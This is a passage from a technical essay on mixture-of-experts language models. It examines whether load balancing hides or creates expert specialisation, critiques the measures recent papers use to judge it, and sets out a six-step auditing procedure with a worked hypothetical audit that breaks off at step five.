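*Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?* (2026) describes each of a Qwen model's 256 experts by 14 numbers, which record how the expert's activations divide among four types of reasoning step and ten stages of a solution. The average cosine similarity between these profiles was above 0.886 in all 40 layers, and the paper interprets this as redundancy in the experts' functional roles. It does not address the possibility that the experts compute different things. Any two experts that follow the overall mix of steps and stages will have nearly identical profiles, whatever they compute.

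Conversely, experts can receive different tokens and still compute the same function. In *Function Over Form*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) record which tokens each expert received as a string of ones and zeros, and add a loss that penalises pairs of experts for having similar strings. In a model with 4.8 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity to 8.443, from 8.460 with a balancing loss over the global batch. They describe the loss as encouraging functional specialisation, but it depends only on routing, so a layer of identical experts could minimise it.

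### Similar hidden states go to similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that routing specialisation comes from the way a model arranges its hidden states. The router is a linear map, a matrix P with one row per expert, so two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. Their first proposition puts a limit on how far the scores can differ:

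$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \le \|P\Pi_r\|\,\|\Pi_r(h_i-h_j)\| + \|P(I-\Pi_r)(h_i-h_j)\|$$

Here $\Pi_r$ keeps only the r strongest directions in the hidden states. If these directions account for nearly all the variation, the last term is negligible, and tokens that are close together along them get nearly the same scores.

Similar router scores do not imply similar hidden states. For example, if two experts have router vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the hidden states (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 10) are far apart, but both give scores of 3 and 1 because both router vectors are zero in the third coordinate. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared pairs of tokens in five released models and found that similar hidden states always had similar scores, while dissimilar ones had either similar or dissimilar scores. In their abstract, they call hidden-state similarity both necessary and sufficient to explain similar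 expert use, but the proposition and these results support only "sufficient".

Even the word "sufficient" needs some care, because a tiny change in scores can change which expert takes the last of the k places. In one experiment, removing the weaker directions from the hidden states, keeping 1,200 of 2,048, left the top-ranked expert unchanged for most tokens but changed the sixth-ranked expert for more than 40 per cent of them.

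This account gives a simple explanation for domain-level differences in load. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 general web texts with 100 mathematical ones and found that hidden states were less similar between the two collections than within either. On this account, that difference leads the router to choose different experts for each collection. Routing also varies with context. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated largely the same experts in the first layer whether it appeared in an everyday sentence or a programming context, but the overlap was smaller in later layers.

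None of this involves the experts' outputs once training has ended. During training, the router's gradient depends on how well the chosen experts performed, so the geometry may partly reflect what the experts could do at the time.

### A balancing loss discourages the use of shared directions

The second proposition is about how balancing affects this geometry. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write each hidden state as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where μ is common to all tokens and the individual parts $\xi_i$ average to zero. They use a simplified balancing loss, the squared distance between the router's mean probabilities and an even split.

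If all the scores are small, the softmax is almost linear. An expert's probability is then about 1/E plus 1/E times the gap between its score and the token's average score. Averaging over tokens cancels the individual parts and leaves only the effect of μ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} \approx \frac{1}{E^2}\sum_{i=1}^{E}(s_i-\bar{s})^2$$

where $s_i$ is the score that μ alone gives expert i, and $\bar{s}$ is the average of these scores. The loss is lowest when μ adds the same amount to every expert's score, in which case it has no influence on which experts the router chooses. With two experts, for example, shared scores of 0.2 and 0 give mean probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45 and a loss of 0.005. In this regime, the loss reaches zero only if the shared scores become equal.

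The small-score assumption matters because it describes a router with almost no preferences. Suppose three tokens have score gaps between expert 1 and expert 2 of −1, −1 and 3.23. Their probabilities for expert 1 are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.96, which average one half, so the simplified loss is zero. But the average gap is 0.41 in favour of expert 1, so the shared direction still affects routing. The simplified loss also uses only mean probabilities, whereas the Switch loss includes token counts and has no effect on the router when those counts are even. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect only a partial effect in real models, because the prediction loss also trains the router.

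The proposition may help explain why balancing over small batches removes domain specialisation. If every token in the balancing scope is code, μ includes whatever marks the text as code, and the loss discourages the router from using that information. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick add that μ changes from one small batch to the next, which could keep the router from finding informative directions. They did not pretrain any models to test this.

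They did look for suppression of the shared direction in released models. In gpt-oss-20b, trained with the AdamW optimiser and a balancing loss, the hidden states of tokens in the same text became more alike in deeper layers. After layer 11, however, their router scores did not become correspondingly more alike, because the router gave less weight to the shared direction. Trinity-Mini-Base, trained with the Muon optimiser and bias balancing, showed no such suppression.

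This contrast can't isolate the effect of the balancing method, because the optimiser differs as well. Trinity's hidden states also did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less of a shared direction to suppress. Comparing DeepSeek-V2-Lite with Moonlight, which has the same architecture, gave the same pattern but has the same problem, since DeepSeek-V2-Lite combines AdamW with a balancing loss and Moonlight combines Muon with no such loss. Separating the two causes would require two models that differ only in how their developers balanced the load.

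### Expert overlap between texts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested whether texts with the same content use the same experts. They ran 60 different models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that together received 80 per cent of the assignments. The overlap between two sets is the number of experts in both divided by the number in either.

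Routing overlapped by about 60 per cent between solutions that different models wrote to the same question, and by about as much between one model's solutions to different questions. It overlapped far more between one model's repeated attempts at the same question. So differences between the models' writing affected routing about as much as the choice of question did.

The 60 per cent figure is hard to interpret by itself, partly because of load balancing. If the load within each solution were perfectly even, each set would have to contain 80 per cent of the experts, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.64/0.96, or 67 per cent. If half the experts were enough, random sets would overlap by only 33 per cent. An auditor who reports this kind of overlap should therefore also report the size of the sets.

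Unrelated texts can also use nearly the same experts. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon had almost identical expert loads while the model was reading them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick used one short handwritten paragraph to find the 12 busiest of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, and disabled the rest. This raised the prediction loss by less than 10 per cent on prompts about four different topics. The loss rose substantially when they included the model's responses, so the disabled experts still mattered.

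They suggest that the late layers were already preparing the response, which in this model tends to begin the same way whatever the prompt. Consistent with this, removing the chat template (the fixed markers around a user's message) weakened the effect, and a model not trained for reasoning didn't show a comparable one. The same explanation may also be relevant to the "standing committee", since that analysis used only the last token of each prompt. An auditor who records routing only on prompts could miss much of the variation between experts.

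### Several features instead of one topic

Tokens with different hidden states can go to the same expert, so an expert need not have a single topic. *RouterInterp* tests this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a few active features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. It estimates how much each feature contributes to an expert's selection in the top k and keeps the features that contribute most for each expert.

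To measure variety, the researchers grouped descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's top 20 features fell into. An expert with one narrow topic would score 1. The average was 10.8 in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, while random assignment would give about 16.6. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than chance would produce, but they still cover many subjects. For example, one expert responded both to C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

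A score of 1 is a strict standard, since a broad topic such as code could cover several clusters. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert, so if several experts respond to code, it splits the code features among them. This may make each expert's list look more varied than it is. These results are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that each expert has one narrow topic than against the idea that each has a broad theme with some exceptions.

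The longer lists of features help predict routing. A language model turned each expert's top 45 features into a written description, and another model used the description to judge whether passages would activate the expert. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the descriptions averaged 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Lists of the expert's most common tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always answering yes would score 0.26. The descriptions capture part of the routing rule but leave a lot out.

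"RouterInterp" gives two reasons why unrelated features might share an expert. Features that rarely occur together don't interfere with each other much, so one expert can apply a different transformation to each. Load balancing over small batches also spreads each domain's tokens across experts, so each expert has to handle several domains.

When an auditor labels an expert "the Spanish expert", Spanish may be only a small fraction of what it handles, as arXiv text was for the OLMoE expert that received nearly every arXiv token. Searching for a single topic for each expert will tend to produce labels that are too narrow or too vague. A list of features with examples is more accurate, although it still describes the expert's inputs rather than what the expert does with them. "RouterInterp" leaves open whether features share an expert because their representations at the router are similar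 or because they need similar processing.

### Comparing experts' outputs

Giving two experts the same hidden state and comparing their outputs directly tests whether they compute the same thing. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, ran all the experts on each token, including those the router had not chosen, and averaged the cosine similarity of their outputs over every pair of experts.

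The models had 32 experts with k = 4 and were trained with either the usual balancing loss or a new loss that pushes the experts' router vectors toward right angles. Both methods kept every expert in use. In the larger model, with 3.14 billion parameters, the lowest reported similarity was 0.0241 with the balancing loss and 0.0028 with the new one, and perplexity was 8.52 and 8.30 respectively. So two models that both use all their experts can differ in how alike those experts are. The difference is small in absolute terms, though, because a similarity of 0.0241 already means that the outputs are almost at right angles. The balancing loss had not produced near-duplicates.

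A layer's experts can be redundant as a group even when the similarity between pairs is low. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) takes each expert's mean output and estimates how many independent directions the means cover. The estimates were at most 63 to 65 per cent of the number of experts. However, averaging discards everything that varies from token to token, and differences in length between the means can also lower such estimates. By one common measure, the stable rank, two outputs at right angles with lengths of 3 and 1 count as only 1.11 directions.

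Comparisons of a layer's combined output can suggest that experts are interchangeable even when comparisons of single experts suggest that they differ. *HDA-MoE* (2026) replaces one chosen expert at a time with one that just missed the top k. When the replaced expert was not the top-ranked one, the combined output had an average cosine similarity of 0.949 with the original. The paper presents this as evidence that such experts are highly substitutable.

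But most of the combined output comes from experts that didn't change. Suppose eight experts have equal weights, and their outputs are equally long and all at right angles to each other. If one is replaced by an expert whose output has the same length and is at right angles to all eight, the similarity between the old and new combined outputs is 0.875. If the replaced expert and its substitute each have half the weight of any of the other seven, the similarity is 0.966. A value of 0.949 is therefore possible even if the substitute's output is unrelated to that of the expert it replaces.

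Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, studied models made by merging the weights of several specialised models. Merging changed the set of chosen experts in 27 to 54 per cent of cases. At the same hidden state, even the most similar pair of incoming and outgoing experts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10, but the combined outputs had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.98.

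Random sets of experts with the same weights and the same number of experts in common produced less similar combined outputs, with a cosine 0.11 to 0.15 lower, at roughly 0.75 to 0.86. The experts in common therefore account for much of the agreement, but the routers also chose replacements that preserved the combined output better than random ones would. Different experts can thus be partly interchangeable as members of a group, and a large change in routing need not mean a large change in what the layer does.

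### Even load with conflicting gradients

Gradients provide evidence about how experts become different. If two examples pull an expert's weights in opposite directions, training on one partly undoes training on the other, no matter how even the load is. *Routing in Gradient Space* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term that rewards the router for grouping examples with similar gradients. For each expert, the term sums the gradients of its assigned examples, squares the length of the sum and divides by the expert's load. Two gradients of length 1 in the same expert score 2 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite.

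The experiments are small. The main comparison of load and specialisation uses two frozen language models, DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B, each with eight experts in its final layer and k = 4. The experts are low-rank adapters, small trainable additions to the frozen network. The researchers trained them for 2,000 steps on mixtures of five to eight English text-classification tasks, with five random seeds.

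They measured specialisation by gradient-mass purity, the share of an expert's total gradient size that comes from its dominant task. Utilisation here means the fraction of experts with at least half of an even load:

| Training method | Load variance | Utilisation | Gradient-mass purity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 0.031 | 52% | 44% | 75.9% |
| Switch-style balancing loss | 0.008 | 75% | 44% | 75.7% |
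| Another load penalty | 0.010 | 73% | 44% | 75.6% |
| Penalty on conflicting assignments | 0.001 | 97% | 42% | 74.4% |
| Gradient-aligned routing | 0.015 | 62% | 56% | 77.0% |

The two balancing penalties cut the load variance by two-thirds or more but left purity almost unchanged. The method with the most even load had the lowest purity and accuracy in the table. Here, even use of the experts didn't produce specialisation by task.

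If every task had equal gradients, routing that ignored the task would give a baseline purity between 12.5 and 20 per cent, depending on the number of tasks. But if one task has much larger gradients than the others, it could dominate every expert and raise purity without any specialisation. The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the 44 per cent itself. Higher purity also did not always come with higher accuracy. In another setting, CAGrad had purer experts than gradient-aligned routing, but its accuracy was 1.84 points lower.

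Purity measures whether an expert's training signal comes mostly from one task. It doesn't measure what the expert has learned from that signal, and two experts with the same dominant task could duplicate or complement each other. No one has tested whether balancing has the same effect during large-scale pretraining.

### Busy experts are not reliably more important per token

Developers who want to shrink a model often remove the experts with the lowest load or the smallest outputs, assuming these matter least. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether such statistics predict the effect of switching off an expert. They studied five layers each from OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, spread from the first mixture-of-experts layer to the last.

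The four statistics were utilisation (how often the router chooses the expert), activation norm (the size of its activations), the variability of those activations, and its mean routing weight when chosen. For each statistic and layer, the researchers sampled 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position they ranked the active experts by the statistic, switched off the highest-ranked one, and measured how much the loss on the next token rose. They did the same for the lowest-ranked expert. If the statistic predicts importance, switching off the highest-ranked expert should raise the loss more than switching off the lowest-ranked one.

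None of the 60 combinations passed the test, which required significance at a corrected threshold and agreement between two statistical methods. Effect sizes (the mean difference divided by its standard deviation) were all below 0.23, and those for utilisation ranged from −0.13 to 0.16.

The one exception came from a separate check that used the routing weight on each token instead of an average over the corpus. In OLMoE's last layer, switching off the active expert with the largest weight did more damage than switching off the one with the smallest (effect size 0.231, p = 0.0013). There was no comparable effect in the other two models.

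The rule used to reject a similar result in Qwen would also reject this exception. Activation variability in Qwen's last layer had an effect size of 0.222, nearly the same as the OLMoE result, but Engmann and colleagues rejected it because the second statistical method gave p = 0.036, above the corrected threshold of 0.01. That method gave p = 0.019 for the OLMoE result, which is also above the threshold. However, OLMoE's effect was larger in the later layers, which is some reason to take it seriously.

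The overall null result also doesn't rule out small effects, which would be hard to detect with 200 positions per test. For activation norm, 14 of the 15 effects are positive, more than chance would usually produce if the tests were independent, so a weak relationship may exist. For utilisation, 10 of 15 are positive, which is consistent with chance.

The test also concerns importance per token. If two experts matter equally on each token they process, but one processes twice as many, removing the busier one from the model will do about twice the total damage. Load can therefore still be relevant to pruning, but it doesn't show that a busy expert contributes more to a given token than a less busy one.

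A further experiment explains why differences between experts were so hard to find. Engmann and colleagues switched off up to seven of the eight active experts in six layers of OLMoE, one layer at a time, starting with the experts with the largest weights. Removing all seven raised the average loss by no more than 0.083 nats in the tested layers from 0 to 9, and by 0.431 nats in the last layer. The median increase in the last layer was below 0.02 nats, but the increase for the worst 5 per cent of tokens was at least 2.6. An auditor who averages over tokens could easily miss the few for which the experts are essential.

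### Ranking the evidence

Switching an expert off gives stronger evidence of its function than measuring its load, but the result can still reflect routing rather than function. Suppose experts 1 and 2 are identical copies, and the router sends all code to expert 1 and all prose to expert 2. Switching off expert 1 harms performance only on code, which makes the expert look specialised for code. But sending the code tokens to expert 2 instead does no harm, because the two experts are identical. Swapping experts therefore tests for functional specialisation more directly than removing one.

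| Evidence | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Load within domains | The router separates these kinds of token | Whether the experts differ |
| Gradients during training | Whether an expert's tokens train it in compatible directions | What the expert has learned |
| Outputs on the same tokens | Whether the experts compute different things | Whether the difference affects predictions |
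| Removing an expert | The model relies on it for these tokens | Whether another expert could do the same work |
| Swapping experts | The replacement can't do the same work | What the original expert does |

The rows run from the weakest evidence for functional specialisation to the strongest. Gradients rank low because they show a pressure toward specialisation, but the experts may not have specialised in response. Comparing experts' outputs ranks below removing or swapping experts because later layers can treat different outputs alike.

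Experiments that remove an expert also need a fair control. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) studied a small model with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 very simple experts per layer. Blocking one expert associated with places lowered the probability of geographic words by 23 per cent on relevant prompts, while blocking a random expert had no effect. But the model uses only about 1 per cent of a layer's experts on each token, so a random expert would usually have been inactive already. A better control would block another expert that was active on the same tokens.

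In their more convincing test, rewriting the place expert's output lowered the probability of geographic words by 46 per cent on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts. Single experts can therefore have specific effects, at least when each one can write to only one direction in the hidden state. But blocking the experts associated with numbers and with connecting words had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them for the test prompts.

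Something close to a swap test on a larger model, OLMoE, clearly shows that its experts are not interchangeable. In merged versions of the model, Wang, Gu and colleagues shuffled the router's scores among the experts, so that each token went to the wrong experts but the number of experts and their weights stayed the same. They then restored the original choices and measured the gain in accuracy on 256 science questions. With four layers shuffled, restoring the choices recovered 12.5 to 14.8 percentage points. With all 16 shuffled, it recovered 26.6 to 32.8 points and brought accuracy back to about 51 per cent, so the shuffled models had been doing no better than guessing among four answers.

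Shuffling a single layer did not reliably lower test scores. With 256 questions, a drop of a few points is hard to detect, and the rest of the model can compensate for much of the damage from one layer. An auditor who swaps two experts in one layer and sees no change in test scores should therefore check the loss on individual tokens before concluding that the experts do the same work.

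## How an auditor can correct for balancing

Swapping experts is the most direct test of whether they do different work, but a layer with 256 experts has 32,640 pairs to swap. Load statistics can show which pairs are worth testing if the auditor first corrects them for balancing. The procedure below does this in six steps, roughly in order of increasing effort. Much of it needs only a routing log, which lists each token's experts and their weights in every layer.

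### 1. Establish how the developers balanced the load

The auditor should find out the balancing method, its formula, strength and scope, any capacity limit, the training data mix, and whether any of these changed late in training. This prevents the most basic error, which is treating expert loads that training pushed toward equality as a discovery about the model.

An auditor needs to know how the balancing biases were updated, not just the name of the method. He and colleagues credit their bias balancing to the 2024 paper that introduced it, but they adjust the biases in proportion to the error, whereas the original method mainly used a fixed step, so the final biases measure different things.

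The same setting can also have different effects as training proceeds. *DeepSeek-V4* gives one weight, 0.0001, for the balancing loss over each sequence, but the training sequences grew from about 4,000 tokens to a million and combined documents from different sources. A sequence could therefore be part of a single document early in training and hundreds of short documents later.

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) introduces a new update rule, "Soft-clamped Momentum Expert Bias Updates", for a model with 400 billion parameters. Judging by the name, earlier bias changes carry over into later ones and something limits their size, so the final biases are not a simple count of overloaded batches.

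Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) announced as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, chooses 16 of 896 experts for each token. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, it has a sigmoid router and uses quantile balancing. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains the method. For each token, the software calculates how far an expert's score falls short of the score it needs to be chosen. It then sets the expert's bias so that the expert reaches that score for exactly its even share of tokens, which in Kimi K3 is 16/896, or 1.8 per cent. The developers combine these shortfalls across all devices, so the load is balanced across the global batch.

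The table below lists the settings for several open models. The entries for DeepSeek, Beam, Trinity and OLMoE come from their developers' reports. The entries for Qwen3, from *Seeing but Not Thinking*, and gpt-oss-20b, from Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, are second-hand.

| Model | Balancing | Other points for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Biases over the batch, step 0.001, later frozen; loss over each sequence, 0.0001 | Biases may be out of date |
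| DeepSeek-V4 | Biases, step 0.001; loss over each sequence, 0.0001 | No learned router in the first three expert layers; proportions of the training mix not disclosed |
| Kimi K3 | Biases from quantile balancing over the global batch | Two shared experts |
| Beam | Biases, step shrinking from 0.001 to zero; loss over each sequence, 0.0005 | Router z-loss, 0.00001; no shared experts |
| Trinity Large | Biases with momentum and a soft limit | Final biases are not simple counts |
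| OLMoE | Loss, 0.01 | No dropped tokens; named training corpora; pooling of counts across processors not disclosed |
| Qwen3 | Loss over the global batch | No shared experts |
| gpt-oss-20b | Loss | Establish the scope before interpreting loads within domains |

These settings describe what the developers asked for, which may differ from what they got. They also apply only to the training mix. In *EasyBalance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran two Qwen3 models and Moonlight on long-document tasks, with the experts spread over eight processors. Uneven load typically left at least 35 per cent of the processors' capacity idle, even though developers normally train such models with balancing.

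### 2. Measure load within domains

The auditor should next calculate each expert's load separately for every domain and layer. If the audit also needs an overall load, the auditor should choose and state a corpus mix, then average the loads across domains, weighting each by that domain's share of the mix.

This keeps an auditor from mistaking an even average for even use in every domain. It also prevents an accidental surplus of code, for example, from making some experts look heavily used.

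When developers don't disclose the training mix, the auditor can still set limits on an expert's overall load, because an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers it averages. If an expert receives 0.3 per cent of the assignments on code, 0.5 on mathematics and 0.4 on web text, its load on any mix of the three must be between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent.

Each layer also needs its own table, because pooling layers partly cancels out their imbalances. Wu and colleagues found that two neighbouring layers in Qwen3-30B overloaded the same processor, out of eight, 12.6 per cent of the time, almost exactly the 12.5 per cent expected by chance.

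One set of labels is rarely enough, because a difference under one labelling can be a side effect of another. The auditor should try at least topic, language, token type and position in the text. For example, Model C routes only by token type, and its corpus might be half code and half prose. If punctuation makes up 40 per cent of the code and 10 per cent of the prose, and the other three token types share the rest equally, the overall load is perfectly even, but the routing mutual information about domain is 0.09 bits.

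Comparing code with prose separately for each token type V solves this problem:

$$I(X;D\,|\,V) = \sum_v p(v)\, I(X;D\,|\,V=v)$$

In Model C this value is zero because all punctuation goes to the same expert in both domains. If it stays well above zero in a real model, the router is responding to more than the type of token. An auditor can control for position in the same way, by comparing only tokens at the same point in a prompt or by leaving out the fixed text that surrounds every question.

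Low mutual information with the labels doesn't necessarily mean the routing is bad. As Li and colleagues point out, different tasks may usefully share an expert if their training signals agree. This step also can't show whether a small difference between domains is real or due to chance.

### 3. Compare the result with shuffled documents

Mutual information calculated from a sample is almost never exactly zero, even if the router ignores the domain, because random differences between domains always count as information. With k = 1 and n independent tokens, the value expected from chance alone is approximately

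$$\frac{(E-1)(D-1)}{2n}\ \text{nats}$$

where E is the number of experts and D the number of domains. The formula follows from a standard result in statistics. Multiplied by 2n, the estimated information approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (E − 1)(D − 1) degrees of freedom, and the mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom.

For 64 experts, seven domains and 100,000 tokens, this gives 63 × 6/200,000, or about 0.0019 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.00014. With only 1,000 tokens it gives roughly 0.19 nats, which is more than the 0.141 nats Hou and Yurtsever measured in the released OLMoE model. A small sample could therefore make a router that ignores domain look more specialised than OLMoE's. Finer labels also raise the chance level, to about 0.11 nats for 100,000 tokens with 350 categories instead of seven.

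Tokens in the same document are not independent, however. A document about Armenia will repeat the word "Armenian", and each repetition may go to the same expert. Suppose an auditor randomly divides 20 novels into two groups and calls them domains. The groups will use the experts somewhat differently because they contain different characters and places. If the auditor then shuffles the labels of individual tokens, every novel is spread over both groups and the difference disappears. This makes the shuffled baseline much too low, so a meaningless division looks like specialisation when compared with it.

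The auditor should shuffle the labels among documents, keeping each document whole and every routing decision unchanged, and then recalculate the information. The average over perhaps 1,000 shuffles is the permutation baseline, and the spread shows how much the result can vary by chance. To test whether topic matters beyond language, the auditor should shuffle topic labels only among documents in the same language.

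Hou and Yurtsever's test set had 1,792 passages of 4,096 tokens each, or 7.3 million tokens. For that many independent tokens, the formula gives a chance level of 0.000026 nats, or less if it accounts for each token's eight assignments. Shuffling whole passages gave a baseline of 0.0007 nats, at least 27 times as much. The formula gives that higher level for only 270,000 independent tokens, or about 150 per passage.

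Their load measurements show the same clumping. In one of their models, the average expert load was 4,096 tokens per training step. The standard deviation for a typical expert was about 300 tokens, compared with the roughly 60 expected from independent, uniform choices.

Even passages can be too small a unit to shuffle if several come from the same document, so the auditor should keep each document's passages together. Every other statistic in the audit, such as purity, also needs its own baseline from the same shuffles.

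A result well above the baseline rules out chance as the explanation, but it doesn't show whether balancing made the differences between domains smaller or larger.

### 4. Compare models trained with different balancing

To measure the effect of balancing, the auditor needs models that share an architecture and training data but differ in how their developers balanced the load. Other references are easier to obtain, but comparisons with them measure something else.

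Comparing the load with a uniform split shows only how uneven the load is. An untrained router isn't a neutral baseline, because even random weights will tend to send code and prose to different experts if the model's hidden states for them already differ. Comparing the trained router with an untrained one shows the combined effect of the prediction loss and the balancing.

A good example of a matched set comes from He and colleagues, who trained models with 128 experts and k = 8 using a loss over local batches, a loss over the global batch, or biases. They also included an extreme case with a loss over each sequence, but used it only to compare load balance and speed.

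*Relax Within, Balance Across* shows how much the choice of reference matters. The paper trained a separate vision-language model for each setting and measured how unevenly image tokens were spread over the experts. With the usual pooled loss, the coefficient of variation within images fell from 0.60 to 0.45 as the loss coefficient rose from 0.001 to 0.1. With the paper's own loss, which weights images and text by their shares of the tokens, it fell from 0.57 to 0.10. A model with a value of 0.45 would therefore look fairly balanced compared with the pooled-loss models, but very uneven compared with the model trained at the strongest setting of the paper's own loss.

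*Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases* (2026) uses matched models to test COAX, a method that steers different categories of text toward different experts. Changing the balancing coefficient also changes the model without COAX, so the researchers trained a new baseline for each coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.01. COAX imposed a clear category structure while hardly changing the balancing loss, so an auditor who matched models by their logged balancing loss would have missed the difference in structure. Strong balancing suppressed COAX's effect.

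A single pair of models may differ by chance. Hou and Yurtsever trained small 64-expert models on seven domains and then on code alone, with six random seeds per method. At the end of training, MaxVio averaged 1.50 (standard deviation 0.07) with the balancing loss and 1.20 (standard deviation 0.20) with fixed-step biases. With only one run of each, the gap could easily have looked twice as large or almost disappeared.

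Most released models have no matched version that differs only in balancing. An auditor can continue training copies of a model under different balancing, but this measures only the effect from that point on, because all the copies inherit the same pretraining. Training small replicas from scratch avoids this problem, but the result may not hold at full size. Comparing Qwen3 with DeepSeek-V3 doesn't isolate the effect of balancing, since the two models differ in many other ways. Without a matched model, the auditor can't establish how the experts would have specialised under different balancing, however detailed the routing log is.

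### 5. Set the biases to zero, if the model has them

In a bias-balanced model, the auditor can rerun the same text and choose experts by their original scores alone. This removes the direct effect of the biases on selection. The rerun should keep any other routing rules, such as DeepSeek-V3's limit on how many nodes each token can be sent to.

An auditor can correct for the balancing biases in two ways. The first is to recalculate the top k without the biases, one layer at a time, from the scores in the routing log. This shows how each bias affected the tokens that reached that layer. The second is to rerun the whole model with every bias set to zero, which also captures the effects on later layers, because using different experts in one layer changes the hidden states in the next. The full rerun, which Hou and Yurtsever used, is better for measuring how the whole model behaves. The recalculation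 takes less compute and is better for locating the effect.

The change can be large. In one of Hou and Yurtsever's small models, which had 64 experts and used proportional steps, the biases had a typical size of 0.04, while the average softmax score was 0.016.

But the rerun doesn't recreate a model trained without balancing, because the biases also affected the original scores during training. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) notes that a router without a balancing loss learns only through the output weights of the chosen experts. The biases affected which experts were chosen, and therefore what the router learned.

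An auditor can't switch off a balancing loss in this way, even one that developers used alongside biases, because its effect is mixed into the router's weights. Even a complete record of the balancing gradients wouldn't let the auditor remove that effect, because subtracting them would leave prediction gradients calculated for a model that was being balanced throughout training. Setting the loss's coefficient to zero after training does nothing, since the loss is used only during training.

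A persistently overloaded expert in such a model is probably one that the prediction loss favours. Hou and Yurtsever point out that once training settles, the pull of the balancing loss on the router's scores must cancel the pull of the prediction loss. If prediction keeps favouring an expert, that expert has to stay somewhat overloaded, because otherwise the balancing loss would exert no pull. In theory, the leftover imbalance shrinks in proportion to 1/α. But in their experiments on code, raising α tenfold from 0.08 to 0.8 cut MaxVio by a factor of only 3.8, so the theory is a rough guide at best. An auditor has no reliable way to calculate what the expert's load would be without balancing.

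### 6. Check gate mass and test the experts

The auditor should also calculate each expert's gate mass. This corrects for experts that receive many tokens because of balancing but have little influence on them.

An auditor needs to split gate mass by domain, just like token counts. *Multi-View Latent MoE* (2026) describes a model in which two routing views share 256 experts. It reports the effective number of experts, which is the exponential of the entropy of gate mass in nats and equals 256 when all experts have the same gate mass. The effective number was 149 for one view and 150 for the other, but 189 for both combined, because each view gave more gate mass to different experts. The combined figure alone would have understated how selective each view was.

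The last part of the step is to remove or swap the experts that look specialised. The auditor should choose them using one set of documents and test them on another. Qwen3-30B has 6,144 experts (128 in each of 48 layers), so some will look specialised in any one sample by chance.

The choice of comparison experts also matters. "Seeing but Not Thinking" identifies mathematics experts in a vision-language model as those the router chooses at least 30 percentage points more often on mathematics problems than on general instructions. It then raises their router scores to improve reasoning. As a control, it raises the scores of the same number of randomly chosen experts in each layer, to test whether disturbing the routing helps by itself. An audit that removes experts needs a stricter control, in which the comparison experts are about equally busy on the same tokens.

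These tests can show what the current experts do, but not how they came to do it. An expert might handle code because balancing diverted code to it early in training, or because it would have specialised in code anyway.

### An invented audit

In a hypothetical example, a company releases a coding model trained first on equal amounts of code and prose, then on code alone. An auditor examines a layer with four experts and k = 1, and finds loads of 26, 25, 25 and 24 per cent on a corpus of code, which gives a MaxVio of 0.04. The auditor first takes this to mean that the router favours no expert and that the experts are interchangeable.

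**Step 1.** According to the documentation, both stages used bias balancing over the global batch throughout and dropped no tokens. The second stage therefore pushed the load on code specifically toward equality. The update rule was meant to produce an even load, so the even load is not evidence that the experts are interchangeable.

**Step 2.** The auditor adds prose and gives both domains equal weight. The loads on prose are 8, 17, 33 and 42 per cent, and the routing mutual information is 0.044 nats. Comparing only tokens of the same type lowers it to 0.030, so differences in vocabulary explain some but not most of the result.

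**Step 3.** The corpus has 400 documents of 250 tokens each. The formula for independent tokens gives a chance level of 0.000015 nats. Across 1,000 shuffles of whole documents, the average is 0.0006 nats and the maximum is 0.003, so the difference between code and prose is not due to chance.

**Step 4.** The company has also released the model from before the code-only stage. On the same text, that model has 0.150 nats of information. Routing therefore became less specialised during the code-only stage, but the data and the task of balancing it both changed, so the auditor can't tell how much of the drop came from each.

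**Step 5.** With the biases set to zero, the loads change considerably:

| Load (%) | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with biases | 26 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Prose, with biases | 8 | 17 | 33 | 42 |
| Code, biases at zero | 58 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Prose, biases at zero | 16 | 20 | 31 | 33 |

The information triples to 0.135 nats. The router does have a strong preference for expert 1 on code, and the biases were overriding it.

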